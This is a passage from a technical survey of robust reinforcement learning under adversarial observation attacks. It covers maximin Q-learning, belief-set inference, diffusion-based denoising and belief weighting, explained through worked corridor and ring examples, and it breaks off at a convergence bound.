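6. **The update.** Move the entry for the true state and the chosen action towards the new target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[R+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s',\pi(\omega_\pi(s'))\bigr)-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The next state then becomes the current one, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

The agent's policy has to cover every observation, because the attacker compares how the agent would respond to each one it could show. Neither the agent's policy nor the attacker's needs to be stored, since a program can compute both from the Q-table as needed. The update needs the true states *s* and *s′*, which the clean training environment provides.

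The last term of the update uses the Q-value, in the real *s′*, of the action that the agent would choose under attack. The attacker picks the observation that it would show in *s′*, and the agent applies the maximin rule to that observation to choose the action. Ordinary Q-learning instead uses the Q-value of the best action in *s′*.

The corridor shows what the attacker's best response can achieve. Suppose *s*₀ has the same Q-values as *s*₁. The maximin agent then steps when it observes *s*₀ or *s*₁ and takes the detour when it observes *s*₂ or *s*₃. The table gives the value of the action each agent takes, first with the true observation and then with the most damaging one:

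| True state | Greedy, no attack | Greedy, attacked | Maximin, no attack | Maximin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| *s*₂ | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *s*₃ | 4 | −10 | 4 | 4 |

The maximin rule prevents the disaster in *s*₃, but in *s*₁ the attacker can hurt only the maximin agent. The attacker shows it *s*₂, and the agent takes a needless detour in case it is in *s*₃.

The agent was never within one cell of *s*₃. The attacker moved the observation one cell from the true state, and the agent then considered states one cell beyond that. In general, the observation can lie ε from the true state, and the worst state in the ball around the observation can lie another ε away in the same direction, so the agent may be guarding against a state 2ε from the true one. An agent that knew the direction of the attacker's shift could ignore such states. Sun and Zheng's bound on the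 loss from pessimism depends on this 2ε distance.

### Why training and deployment use the same rule

Sun and Zheng argue that using the maximin rule at both stages removes the mismatch they criticise in SA-DQN and WocaR, because the agent practises the decisions it will later have to make.

The corridor illustrates a further reason. Suppose the agent stands at a junction that it can observe unambiguously. One way leads into the corridor at *s*₁ and the other leads to an outside path worth 8, with no penalty or discounting for the moves themselves. After ordinary training, the value of entering the corridor is 10, which is the return if the agent then steps forward from *s*₁. CARRL uses these same values, so its agent enters. The attacker then shows *s*₂, and the agent takes the detour and receives 6.

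Algorithm 1 gives entering the corridor a target of 6, so its agent takes the outside path. An agent that used ordinary Q-values and was cautious only when choosing an action would not have avoided the corridor, because the observation at the junction is clear and the trouble comes later. The choice between the narrow and the wide bridge in fog has the same structure.

Training with cautious actions may also reduce the problem that Everett and colleagues met, because the agent visits the states those actions lead to and learns their values. But each change in the Q-table can change both policies, and therefore the targets, so the values may not converge. Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether the pessimistic target adds much in practice by training with one rule and deploying with another.

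### Three versions of the pessimistic target

Games and other large environments need a network instead of a table. Sun and Zheng's deep versions start from an ordinary trained DQN and replace the ε-ball with a smaller set *M* of states that the agent infers from its observations. The target for the *i*-th stored transition, as printed, is

$$y_i=R_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{m\in M_i}Q'(m,a')$$

where *Q′* is the lagging copy of the network. This is not the network equivalent of Algorithm 1's update. Algorithm 1 uses the maximin rule to select an action and then takes that action's value in the real next state. The deep target takes the maximin value itself, the lowest value of that action over the whole set. If the set contains the true next state, the deep target can never be the higher of the two for the same observation.

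Venkatesh and colleagues give a third version for their table-based agent, although they describe it as following Sun and Zheng's algorithms. They take the maximin value over states that are possible after the action and lie within ε of the *true* next state, *s′*. All three versions give different values in the corridor. The table below shows the value each target assigns to the next state, before discounting, if the agent has no history to narrow the possibilities. The values for the deep target are based on an assumed set containing every state within one cell of the attacked observation of *s′*.

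| True next state | Greedy target | Algorithm 1 | Deep target | Venkatesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 10 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| *s*₂ | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| *s*₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the row for *s*₁, which matters most, Algorithm 1's value of 6 is what the deployed agent would get under attack. The deep target is too low because it values the detour as if the agent were in *s*₃. The third target is too high because stepping looks safe from *s*₁, where *s*₃ is out of range, but the deployed agent would observe *s*₂ and take the detour. Results for one version of the pessimistic target therefore may not carry over to another.

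The deep target also has a problem with its time index. A Bellman target should use the value of the situation *after* the action, but Sun and Zheng's pseudocode stores each transition as (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁, *M*ₜ) and minimises over *M*ₜ, the set from which the agent chose *a*ₜ. Read literally, the target combines the reward for an action with the value of the situation before that action.

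That would remove most of the information Q-learning learns from. Unless the episode ended at once, two actions taken from the same set with the same reward would get the same target, even if one led towards the goal and the other towards a trap. In Sun and Zheng's grid experiment, the agent loses one point for every move until it reaches the gold or the bomb, so almost all moves would look equally good. Yet their trained agent usually finds the gold, so the most likely explanation is a misprint, with the next step's set, *M*ₜ₊₁, intended. Anyone reimplementing the method from the pseudocode should use that set.

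The attacker used in training also differs. Algorithm 1 computes an exact best response to the maximin policy. The deep versions use ten steps of PGD to look for a damaging observation, and in their pseudocode this search targets the greedy policy, although the agent acts by the maximin rule. In the corridor, such an attacker would gain nothing by showing *s*₂ when the true state is *s*₁, because a greedy agent steps in either case. The deep agent could therefore train without encountering the attack that works against its maximin rule.

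### What an average would change

Sun and Zheng mention that the agent could instead maximise the average or the best value over the ball, which would trade robustness against performance differently. In the corridor example, an agent using the best-case rule would take the step, whose best value is 10, compared with 6 for the detour. With equal weights, the average is 3 for the step and 5 for the detour, so an agent using the average would take the detour, as it would under the maximin rule.

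This agreement depends on which states are in the set and how they are weighted. Adding two more safe cells like *s*₁ would raise the step's average to 5.8 and the detour's only to 5.4, so the averaging agent would step even though *s*₃ is just as dangerous. Unequal weights can also make it step. If the agent thinks it is in *s*₃ with probability *p*, and otherwise in *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability, stepping has the higher average whenever *p* is below 2/9.

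Against an attacker, the agent has no reliable way to choose *p*. Venkatesh and colleagues object that an average mixes the bad state with harmless ones, even though the attacker can pick the bad one. If the agent steps whenever it observes *s*₂, an attacker that knows this will show *s*₂ every time the agent is in *s*₃. Choosing the action with the highest minimum value requires no probabilities that the attacker could exploit.

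The case for averaging is stronger with ordinary sensor noise, because the noise does not depend on what the agent will do. Everett and colleagues found that under uniform random noise on CartPole, CARRL did best with an assumed budget smaller than the noise's real range, because guarding against the whole range was too cautious. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a strict worst case would have to include every state. They suggest instead using a ball of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors in a single reading.

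A single state can determine an action's lowest value, however unlikely that state is, so the maximin rule depends heavily on which states are in the set. If the agent in the corridor could use its earlier moves to rule out *s*₃, the lowest values would be 9 for the step and 5 for the detour, so it would choose the step.

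## How belief inference works: narrowing the set of possible true states

To rule out states such as *s*₃, Sun and Zheng have the agent keep a belief set, *M*ₜ, of every state still possible at time *t* given its observations and actions so far. The agent then applies the maximin rule to this set instead of the whole ε-ball.

### The exact update

At the start of an episode the agent knows only that the true state lies within ε of what it observes, so *M*₀ = B_ε(*s̃*₀). After each action *a*ₜ it pushes every state in the set through the dynamics, then keeps the results that agree with the next observation:

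$$M'_t=\{\,s' : P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0 \text{ for some } s\in M_t\,\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M'_t\cap B_\varepsilon(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

Suppose the agent in the corridor first observes *s*₀, so its belief set is {*s*₀, *s*₁}. The agent moves one cell to the right, which changes the belief set to {*s*₁, *s*₂}. It now observes *s*₂, whose ε-ball is {*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃}. Only *s*₁ and *s*₂ are in both sets, so the agent rules out *s*₃. Stepping is now worth at least 9, so the agent steps.

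The update accounts for whether a transition is possible, but not for how likely it is. If the floor were slippery and even one move in a million carried the agent two cells, *s*₃ would stay in the set and the agent would take the detour. History therefore helps most when the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

The set does not always narrow, even when the dynamics are deterministic. In a longer corridor with numbered cells, an unattacked agent in cell 5 observes cell 5 and believes {4, 5, 6}. After it moves right, the set becomes {5, 6, 7}, and the unaltered observation of cell 6 rules out none of these. The agent can walk the whole corridor without the set ever shrinking below three candidates. An attacker who always shifts the observation one cell to the right also leaves three.

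An attacker who changes the direction of the error reveals the agent's true position. Suppose the agent is in cell 5 and observes cell 6, so its belief set is {5, 6, 7}. It moves right, to cell 6, and the attacker now shows it cell 5. The pushed set is {6, 7, 8} and the new ε-ball is {4, 5, 6}. Only cell 6, the true cell, is in both.

This may explain a measurement by Venkatesh and colleagues on a five-by-five grid where the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent had to consider an average of 3.64 possible cells without an attack, but only 2.53 under attack.

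Walls can also narrow the belief set. If an agent at the left end of the corridor believes {*s*₀, *s*₁} and tries to move left, it must end up in *s*₀. But an agent using this method will not bump into a wall to find out where it is, because its Q-function assigns values to true states, not to belief sets, and so does not value a move for reducing uncertainty.

### Why the true state is never lost

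A belief set is sound if it is certain to contain the true state. It can be proved by induction that the exact update keeps the set sound. The altered observation must be within ε of the true state, and distance is symmetric, so *s*₀ lies in B_ε(*s̃*₀), which is *M*₀. Now suppose *s*ₜ is in *M*ₜ. The environment moved from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ under the action *a*ₜ, so that transition has positive probability and *s*ₜ₊₁ is in *M′*ₜ. Since *s*ₜ₊₁ is also within ε of *s̃*ₜ₊₁, it lies in the intersection of *M′*ₜ and B_ε(*s̃*ₜ₊₁), which is *M*ₜ₊₁.

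The set is also as small as it can be for an agent that knows only the dynamics, the budget and its own history. Every state in *M*ₜ₊₁ has a possible predecessor in *M*ₜ, which has one in *M*ₜ₋₁, and so on back to the start, so each is the end of a complete path that obeys the dynamics and stays within ε of every observation. The agent therefore cannot rule out any of them.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true state only if the attacker stays within the budget ε and the agent's model includes every transition that can happen. Setting ε too high only enlarges the set, but setting it too low, or omitting a rare transition from the model, can exclude the true state. An empty intersection means that at least one of these assumptions has failed, but a non-empty one does not show whether they hold. When the intersection is empty, Venkatesh and colleagues' agent falls back on the greedy rule,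 though this never happened in the 50 runs where they logged the belief.

Dropping the true state from the belief set can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor believes {*s*₀, *s*₁}, is in *s*₁, and moves right. Its wheels slip and carry it two cells, to *s*₃, but its model allows only one-cell moves. The attacker shows it *s*₂. The update again returns {*s*₁, *s*₂}, the agent steps, and it receives −10. Without memory, it would have considered *s*₃, taken the detour, and received 4. The opposite error, keeping *s*₃ in the set when the agent is in *s*₂, reduces the reward only from 9 to 5.

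The mistake can also last, because the next belief set contains only successors of the wrong states. The true state returns to the set only if it is a successor of one of them.

Control engineers have used sets in this way since the late 1960s. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) estimated the state of a linear system whose disturbances and measurement errors were known only to lie in given bounded sets. When the bound applied to the total energy of the errors, the set of states compatible with the observations was exactly an ellipsoid, and they gave equations for its centre and shape. When the bound applied to each error separately, as ε does here, they computed an ellipsoid that enclosed the set. In related work on minimax reachability, they discussed how this "unknown but bounded" estimation relates to control under worst-case disturbances.

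The older theory also applies to attacks because it assumes nothing about how the errors arise. The induction above uses only the limit on what the attacker can do, not the attacker's strategy.

### Interval boxes from known dynamics

Sun and Zheng's exact procedure loops over every state in the belief set and every state in the environment. That works for a small grid, but not for continuous positions or screen images. An approximation remains sound if its only errors are extra states in the set, as with the enclosing ellipsoid.

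Venkatesh and colleagues represent the set of possible true states as a box, with one interval for each coordinate. In their continuous grid world, each move shifts the agent by 0.5 and ε is 0.25. If the agent observes *x* = 2.0, its true *x* lies between 1.75 and 2.25. A move to the right shifts this interval to 2.25–2.75. If the agent then observes 2.75, its true *x* must also lie between 2.5 and 3.0, which narrows the interval to 2.5–2.75, half its original width.

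Near a wall, the agent can move from some positions in the box but not from others, so the new set of possible positions may no longer be a box. The program then takes the smallest box that contains both the old box and its shifted copy. This adds positions the agent cannot occupy but never removes any that it can.

In CartPole, the state has four coordinates: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The program applies the equations of motion to whole intervals of values. These intervals can narrow greatly if the attacker controls only some of the sensors. When Venkatesh and colleagues let the attack alter the position and angle by up to 0.05 but left the velocities untouched, the intervals for position and angle averaged 0.0089 in width, compared with 0.10 without history. With accurate velocities, the agent can calculate how far the position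 will shift, so the intervals hardly grow between observations and each new observation can narrow them further.

Even if the box is sound, the decision may not be, because the maximin rule requires the lowest Q-value anywhere in the box, and the program evaluates the network only at certain points (a three-by-three lattice in the grid world and 16 points on CartPole). It would miss a lower Q-value between these points. On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues also tried an interval bound on the Q-values over the whole box, which covers the points in between in the same way as CARRL's certified bounds.

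### BP-DQN: learned particles

Using boxes to represent the set of possible true states requires the equations of motion. BP-DQN (belief-enriched pessimistic DQN) instead learns from examples to predict the true state. It is Sun and Zheng's version for low-dimensional states such as coordinates.

Belief inference uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a collection of weighted guesses called particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle forward and gives more weight to those that fit the new observation. An ordinary recurrent network compresses the whole history into a single vector. *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) combined the two in the PF-RNN, a recurrent network that carries several weighted vectors and learns how to update them. This was meant to approximate the belief better without using a longer vector, which would need more training data.

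Sun and Zheng train the PF-RNN before they train the agent, using 30 trajectories recorded in the clean training environment with the agent and the attacker both behaving randomly. During play, the network turns the observations and actions so far into 30 particles, and an output layer converts each particle into a predicted true state. These 30 predictions are the belief set. The maximin rule does not use the particles' weights, so an unlikely prediction counts as much as a likely one.

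This belief is not sound, because thirty points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact true state. The method relies on at least one point being close enough to the true state to have similar Q-values. The network also learned from random attacks on a randomly moving agent, whereas a trained agent visits different places and a real attacker chooses its changes deliberately. If all the predictions cluster around the wrong position, the agent will ignore the dangerous state, as it did after the wheel slip.

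The published pseudocode only partly guards against this. During training, it discards predictions that lie more than ε from the current observation, but it has no rule for the case where none remain. The pseudocode for the deployed agent uses the ε-ball only at the first step. After that, the agent chooses its action using predictions made before the current observation arrived. Intersecting the predictions with the ε-ball at every step of deployment would remove impossible candidates, but it could not restore a true state that the network failed to predict.

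Venkatesh and colleagues tried a similar learned particle belief on CartPole and abandoned it because the resulting agent did much worse than an ordinary DQN, even without an attack. The same trained network also did worse than the ordinary DQN under the greedy rule, so the belief was not the only problem. Their main results use the interval box instead, so they do not test BP-DQN's belief.

### Why pixel noise is easier to undo than a false coordinate

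In a grid world with continuous coordinates, almost every altered observation is itself a possible state. If the agent is at (3.0, 4.0) and the attacker reports (3.4, 4.0), the agent can detect the change only from the history. Sun and Zheng found that the true and altered states in their grid world had very similar distributions, so a denoising model had almost nothing to learn from.

Screen images are different because the game can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible 84-by-84 images, and an attack that adjusts pixels independently will almost always produce an image outside that fraction. Pong, for example, has a white bar whose pixels always have brightness 236 out of 255. A PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 moves them to values between 221 and 251, and no real Pong screen contains a bar like that.

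Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, define valid states as those the environment can reach under some policy. By their definition, an altered image changes the meaning of the scene only if the nearest valid state is no longer the true one. In their example, a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 adds clearly visible noise to the view from a simulated car but leaves the pedestrians in the same places.

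Under this definition, an agent can do without history if any two valid screens differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. No observation can then be within ε of both, so each observation is compatible with exactly one valid screen, the true state. With a budget of 15/255, a difference of 31 brightness levels in one pixel is enough. Moving a bright ball across a dark background will usually produce more than that.

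An agent could in principle build a sound belief set by finding every valid screen in the ε-ball. Sun and Zheng considered this too hard for images because it is difficult to check whether a screen is valid. They instead trained a model to move the observation towards the valid screens.

### DP-DQN: denoising the observation

DP-DQN (diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN) uses a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. Training takes a clean screen *x*₀ and adds noise in many small steps:

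$$x_i=\sqrt{1-\beta_i}\;x_{i-1}+\sqrt{\beta_i}\;z_i$$

Here *z*ᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise and βᵢ sets its strength at step *i*. The network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, which allows the process to be run in reverse. An image generator starts from pure noise and runs all the reverse steps, while DP-DQN starts from the observation and runs only a few, treating the attack as a small amount of leftover noise.

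The training data are 30 trajectories of clean play by a trained agent. Each reverse step has a random component, so repeated runs from the same observation give slightly different images. The agent generates four of these images and applies the maximin rule to them.

Denoising needs to make the true screen and the altered one look alike, but the result does not have to match the true screen exactly. Sun and Zheng also denoise the true screens before storing them for training, so the Q-function learns from images with the same distortions. In Pong, the model brought the true and altered screens closer together at all three budgets tested.

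The slower version, DP-DQN-O, uses a standard diffusion model and takes 10 reverse steps per decision for budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and 30 for 15/255. The faster DP-DQN-F uses progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains a new model to do in one step what the previous model did in two. Starting from 1,024 steps, seven rounds would produce a model that goes from noise to image in eight steps. DP-DQN-F uses models with 32 to 128 steps and runs one to four of those steps per decision.

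Sun and Zheng describe the method as independent of ε, because additional reverse steps did not lower the return in their test. The decision rule is independent of ε, since it contains no ε-ball, but the slow version used more reverse steps at the largest budget, and the settings of the distilled version, DP-DQN-F, varied with both the budget and the attack. DP-DQN-F adds random noise to the observation before cleaning it. In Pong at 15/255, the amount of noise was 10/255 against PGD and PA-AD but 1/255 against MinBest. A deployed agent would not know which attack it faced, so these settings relied on information that would normally be unavailable.

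The four images are not a sound belief because they all come from the same observation and the same network. If the network erases a faint ball, it may erase it from all four. DP-DQN also does not use earlier observations when it denoises. If an attacker could show a different but valid screen, there would be no noise to remove. Sun and Zheng suggest combining denoising with a history-based belief against such an attacker, but did not build it.

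### DMBP: denoising with history

DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor; Yang and Xu, 2024) uses history in a diffusion model. Its setting is offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot practise in the environment, so it cannot train against a simulated attacker. Yang and Xu also object that policies trained to be smooth are too conservative and too sensitive to the scale of the noise.

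DMBP works on sensor readings such as a robot's joint angles, not on images. It denoises each reading using the agent's recent history, so it can correct a reading that looks plausible by itself but does not follow from what came before. It then passes a single estimate of the true state to an ordinary policy. Because the policy receives only one candidate, it cannot consider the worst case across several possible states, and the agent has no protection if the estimate is wrong.

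Each estimate also becomes part of the history for the next one, so errors can build up, though *DMBP*'s training tries to reduce this. The starting state matters for the same reason, and *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), which used DMBP in its experiments, reports that DMBP relies on the true initial state. That state is valuable information because an agent that knew it exactly and had a perfect model of deterministic dynamics could work out every later state without any observations. The same paper found that users must set DMBP's number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise.

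| Method | Sound? | Uses history? | Needs known dynamics? | Needs ε when deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interval box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BP-DQN | No | Yes | No, learns from trajectories | Only for the first step, as printed |
| DP-DQN | No | No | No | Not in the rule, but the tests tuned settings to the budget |
| DMBP | No | Yes | No, learns from recordings | Not directly, but the number of steps depends on the noise |

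### Weighting states by their use to an attacker

Belaire and colleagues replace the hard minimum with a belief distribution, *b*, which gives each possible true state a probability. They argue that maximising the worst case sacrifices too much return when nobody is attacking.

If the agent knew the attacker's strategy, it could update this distribution by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P_o(\tilde s'\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

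Here, *P*ₒ(*s̃′* | *s′*) is the probability that the attacker shows *s̃′* when the true state is *s′*, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The exact belief set contains every state that this formula gives a positive probability for at least one attacker within the budget. The set doesn't include the probabilities because the agent does not know *P*ₒ.

Belaire and colleagues measure the damage from an attack by the adversarial counterfactual error, or ACoE:

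$$\mathrm{ACoE}=V(\tilde s)-U(b)$$

*V*(*s̃*) is the return the policy would earn if the observation were true and nobody attacked, and *U*(*b*) is its return under attack when the true state follows the belief *b*. Because *U* is hard to compute, they replace the error with a sum of differences in reward, the cumulative ACoE:

$$\delta(\tilde s,b)=R(\tilde s,a)-R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[\delta(\tilde s',b')\bigr],\qquad R(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

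Here *a* is the policy's action. The first two terms compare the reward the agent would expect if it trusted the observation with what it should expect given its belief. Belaire and colleagues prove that the gap between δ and the ACoE is at most γ*K*Ξ/(1 − γ), where *K* is the highest value of any state and Ξ bounds how much the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 99*K*Ξ, which is informative only if Ξ is about 0.01 or less. In a deterministic environment, any attack that always alters the next observation can make Ξ equal to 1. They also prove a version with a different distance, which accounts for how far apart the observations are.

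The DQN version of their method trains one network for the ordinary Q-function and another for δ, then takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(\tilde s,a)-\lambda\,\delta(\tilde s,a)$$

The parameter λ, set to 0.2 in the experiments, controls how much return the agent will give up for robustness, whereas the hard minimum has no such parameter.

To train δ, the agent needs a belief distribution, but it knows neither the dynamics nor the attacker. Belaire and colleagues construct one from the current observation by asking which true states would have given an attacker a reason to show it. An attack is useful only if it changes what the agent does. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Adversary-aware belief estimation, or A2B, uses it directly:

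$$b(s)=\frac{e^{D(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(\tilde s))}}{\sum_{s'\in B_\varepsilon(\tilde s)}e^{D(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(\tilde s))}}$$

A state gets more weight the more the agent's behaviour there would differ from its behaviour at the observation. Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation, A3B, also considers whether the attacker had a better option:

$$b(s)=\frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'\in B_\varepsilon(\tilde s)}e^{z(s')}},\qquad z(s)=\frac{D(\pi(\tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(s))}{D(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s))}$$

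ν(*s*) is the observation that a strong attacker, simulated with 50 steps of PGD, would show in state *s*. If *s̃* changes the agent's behaviour as much as ν(*s*) would, the score *z*(*s*) is 1. If ν(*s*) would have been far more disruptive, the score is close to 0, because an attacker in that state would probably not have chosen *s̃*. When the ε-ball is continuous, both methods use a random sample of states from it, ten in the main experiments.

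In the corridor, suppose the policy steps with probability 0.95 in *s*₀ and *s*₁, 0.9 in *s*₂ and 0.1 in *s*₃. If the agent observes *s*₂, the formulas give these beliefs:

| Possible true state | Chance of stepping there | A2B weight | A3B weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 0.95 | 13% | 42% |
| *s*₂ | 0.90 | 13% | 16% |
| *s*₃ | 0.10 | 74% | 42% |

Both beliefs give *s*₃ much more weight than an equal split over three states would. If the agent averaged the corridor's Q-values using either belief as the weights, it would take the detour. Weighting by belief therefore removes part of the objection to plain averages.

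A3B gives *s*₁ as much weight as *s*₃, even though showing *s*₂ to an agent in *s*₁ barely changes its behaviour. This is because A3B scores each state by comparing the observation's effect with that of the attacker's best option in that state, and in *s*₁ even the best option has little effect. If the simulated attack finds the largest change, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so no state can have more than *e* ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. One dangerous state among ten can then receive at most about 23% of the total weight.

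A2B and A3B both favour states that imply an attack. They always give the observation itself the lowest score, because its divergence from itself is zero, even though the observation is the true state when nobody attacks. Only the ordinary Q-function and a small λ can therefore keep the method from overcorrecting in clean conditions.

The divergence is also only a proxy for harm, because switching between two equally good actions can produce a large divergence without doing any harm. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs their method infers depend on this measure, but they found it worked better than the alternatives they tried, including the distance between states and the lowest reward.

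Both beliefs also have versions that use pairs of consecutive observations, though the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the history. These versions compare the agent's behaviour on possible pairs of true states with its behaviour on the observed pair, but they contain no transition probabilities. They therefore still allow a pair in which the agent jumps from *s*₀ to *s*₃ in one move, whereas the exact update used the agent's move to exclude *s*₃.

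## Evidence from proofs: what pessimism guarantees and what it does not

CARRL's certificate covers only a single decision. The ideal for a whole episode would be a Stackelberg policy, but Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a policy may not exist for an agent that uses only its current observation.

### No policy may be best from every starting state

Their example has three states in a ring, A, B and C. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for leaving A and 1 for staying in B or C, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix differ slightly, but its reported values require this version.)

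| Policy | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B and C, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Always staying earns 100 from B and from C, so a policy that is best from every state must also earn 100 from both. To earn 100 from B, the agent must stay at every step, and because the attacker can show it any state, it must stay whatever it observes. But then it earns nothing from A, where tossing a coin earns 50, so no policy is best from every state.

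Zhang and colleagues also use the ring to prove that sometimes no deterministic policy can match a random one from every starting state. Each of the ring's eight deterministic policies does worse than the coin-flip policy from at least one start. This affects pessimistic Q-learning because the maximin rule picks one action for each observation. In the ring, every observation leaves the same three possible true states, so a maximin agent must always stay or always move. From its worst starting state it earns at most 33, while the coin-flip policy earns 50.

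The problem becomes solvable if the probability of each starting state is known and the aim is the highest average return under the worst attack. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that some policy achieves this maximum when the sets of states and actions are finite. The proof covers several agents, each with its own attacker, and a single agent is a special case. For one agent, the maximum exists because a policy is a finite list of probabilities and the worst-case average return changes continuously with them.

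The best policy still depends on the starting probabilities. If the agent is equally likely to start in A, B or C, the best policy in the ring is to stay every time, which earns 67 on average. If it always starts in A, the best policy is to stay about nine times in ten, which earns about 61.

Sun and Zheng credit the existence result to a 2023 paper by He and colleagues. Han and colleagues instead describe that paper as proving that a Nash equilibrium exists when the attacker must show a different observation in every true state. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) also describes a proof that a Nash equilibrium exists under certain conditions. The condition Han and colleagues give rules out the attack in the ring, because that attack shows A both when the agent is in B and when it is in C.

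Sun and Zheng use the existence result to define an approximate equilibrium, which requires a single policy whose return under attack, from every starting state, is within a constant of the highest that any policy could earn from that state under attack. They leave open how to find such a policy. Their own theorem compares the agent's return with the best return possible when nobody attacks.

### Why the best defence is hard to compute

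McMahan and colleagues prove NP-hardness by starting from a POMDP in which each state produces one fixed observation. They turn it into a defence problem by allowing the attacker only one observation in each state, the one the POMDP produces. A method that solved every defence problem would therefore also solve every such POMDP, and even approximating the best memoryless policy for these POMDPs is NP-hard.

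The attacker in this construction has no choices, so the difficulty comes only from the missing information. The construction does not use ε-balls, which always contain the true state, but a small change adapts it to them. If all states that share an observation lie within ε of one another and far from the rest, the attacker can show the same state throughout each cluster, and an agent without memory cannot tell the cluster's members apart.

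McMahan and colleagues show that if the attacker can alter actions, rewards or the true state but not observations, the best defence can be computed in polynomial time. The agent then knows the state before it acts. When the number of steps is fixed, the defence can be computed backwards from the last step, by finding the attacker's best reply to each action and then the agent's best action. This method fails when observations are altered, because the agent has to make the same choice of action in several true states.

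One sweep of pessimistic Q-learning over a table also takes polynomial time, so unless P = NP, a polynomial number of sweeps cannot always produce a near-optimal defence.

### Pessimistic iteration need not converge

For their proofs, Sun and Zheng use a version of Algorithm 1 that knows the transition probabilities and updates the whole table at once. Each sweep computes the maximin policy π_n and the attack ω_n from the current table Q_n, then sets

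$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_n\bigl(s',\pi_n(\omega_n(s'))\bigr)$$

Ordinary Q-iteration uses the highest Q-value in *s′* instead. It converges when γ is below 1 because it is a contraction, meaning that applying a sweep to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its old size.

Sun and Zheng show with three states that a pessimistic sweep can do the opposite. Every action leads to state Y, and the attacker can show any state. The two tables are:

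| Action | Table 1: X, Y, Z | Lowest | Table 2: X, Y, Z | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 12, 11, 3 | 3 | 4, 2, −2 | −2 |
| *b* | 12, 10, 2 | 2 | 4, 0, −1 | −1 |
| *c* | 12, 8, 1 | 1 | 4, 1, −3 | −3 |

The largest difference between the tables is 10, for action *b* in Y. The maximin rule chooses *a* from the first table, where its value in Y is 11, and *b* from the second, where its value in Y is 0. After one sweep, every entry is its reward plus 11γ in the first table and just its reward in the second. The tables now differ by 11γ, which is more than 10 if γ exceeds 10/11. The greedy rule would have used the values 11 and 2, so the difference would have shrunk to 9γ.

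This rules out the usual proof of convergence, but the sweeps still converge in this environment. After the first sweep, every entry is its reward plus the same constant, so the maximin action never changes.

Maximin updates can fail to converge even in an environment with only two rooms. Let γ be 0.5, and let the attacker show either room at any time. Staying earns 0 in the left room and 3 in the right. Switching rooms earns −2 from the left and 1 from the right. If the agent always stays, the rooms are worth 0 and 6. Switching once is then worth 1 from either room, while the lowest value of staying is 0, so the maximin rule selects switching. If the agent always switches, the rooms are worth −2 and 0. Staying once is then worth at least −1, while the lowest value of switching is −2, so the rule selects staying. The values produced by either action therefore lead the rule to select the other.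 Starting from a table of zeros, the sweeps repeat the pattern stay, stay, switch forever.

Both examples concern Algorithm 1's target. The deep target and the version in Venkatesh and colleagues use the maximin value itself, which is 3 in the first table above and −1 in the second, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 4γ. In general, a maximin value over a fixed set of states cannot change by more than the largest change in any table entry, so these updates are contractions when γ is below 1 and the candidate sets stay fixed. Sun and Zheng's counterexample therefore does not apply to the target in Venkatesh and colleagues, although they cite it for that target. Convergence in practice is still unproved because the candidate sets depend on the agent's history and the attack, both of which change during training.

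### Sun and Zheng's bound

Even if the table never settles, Sun and Zheng can limit how far the agent's return falls below the best return without an attacker. They assume that the environment changes gradually from state to state. Between two states a distance *d* apart, the reward for an action may differ by at most *l*_r *d*, and the probability of reaching any particular next state by at most *l*_p *d*. Rewards may not exceed R_max. The proof also needs a limit on negative rewards, and rewards between 0 and R_max are enough. Their Theorem 1 is then

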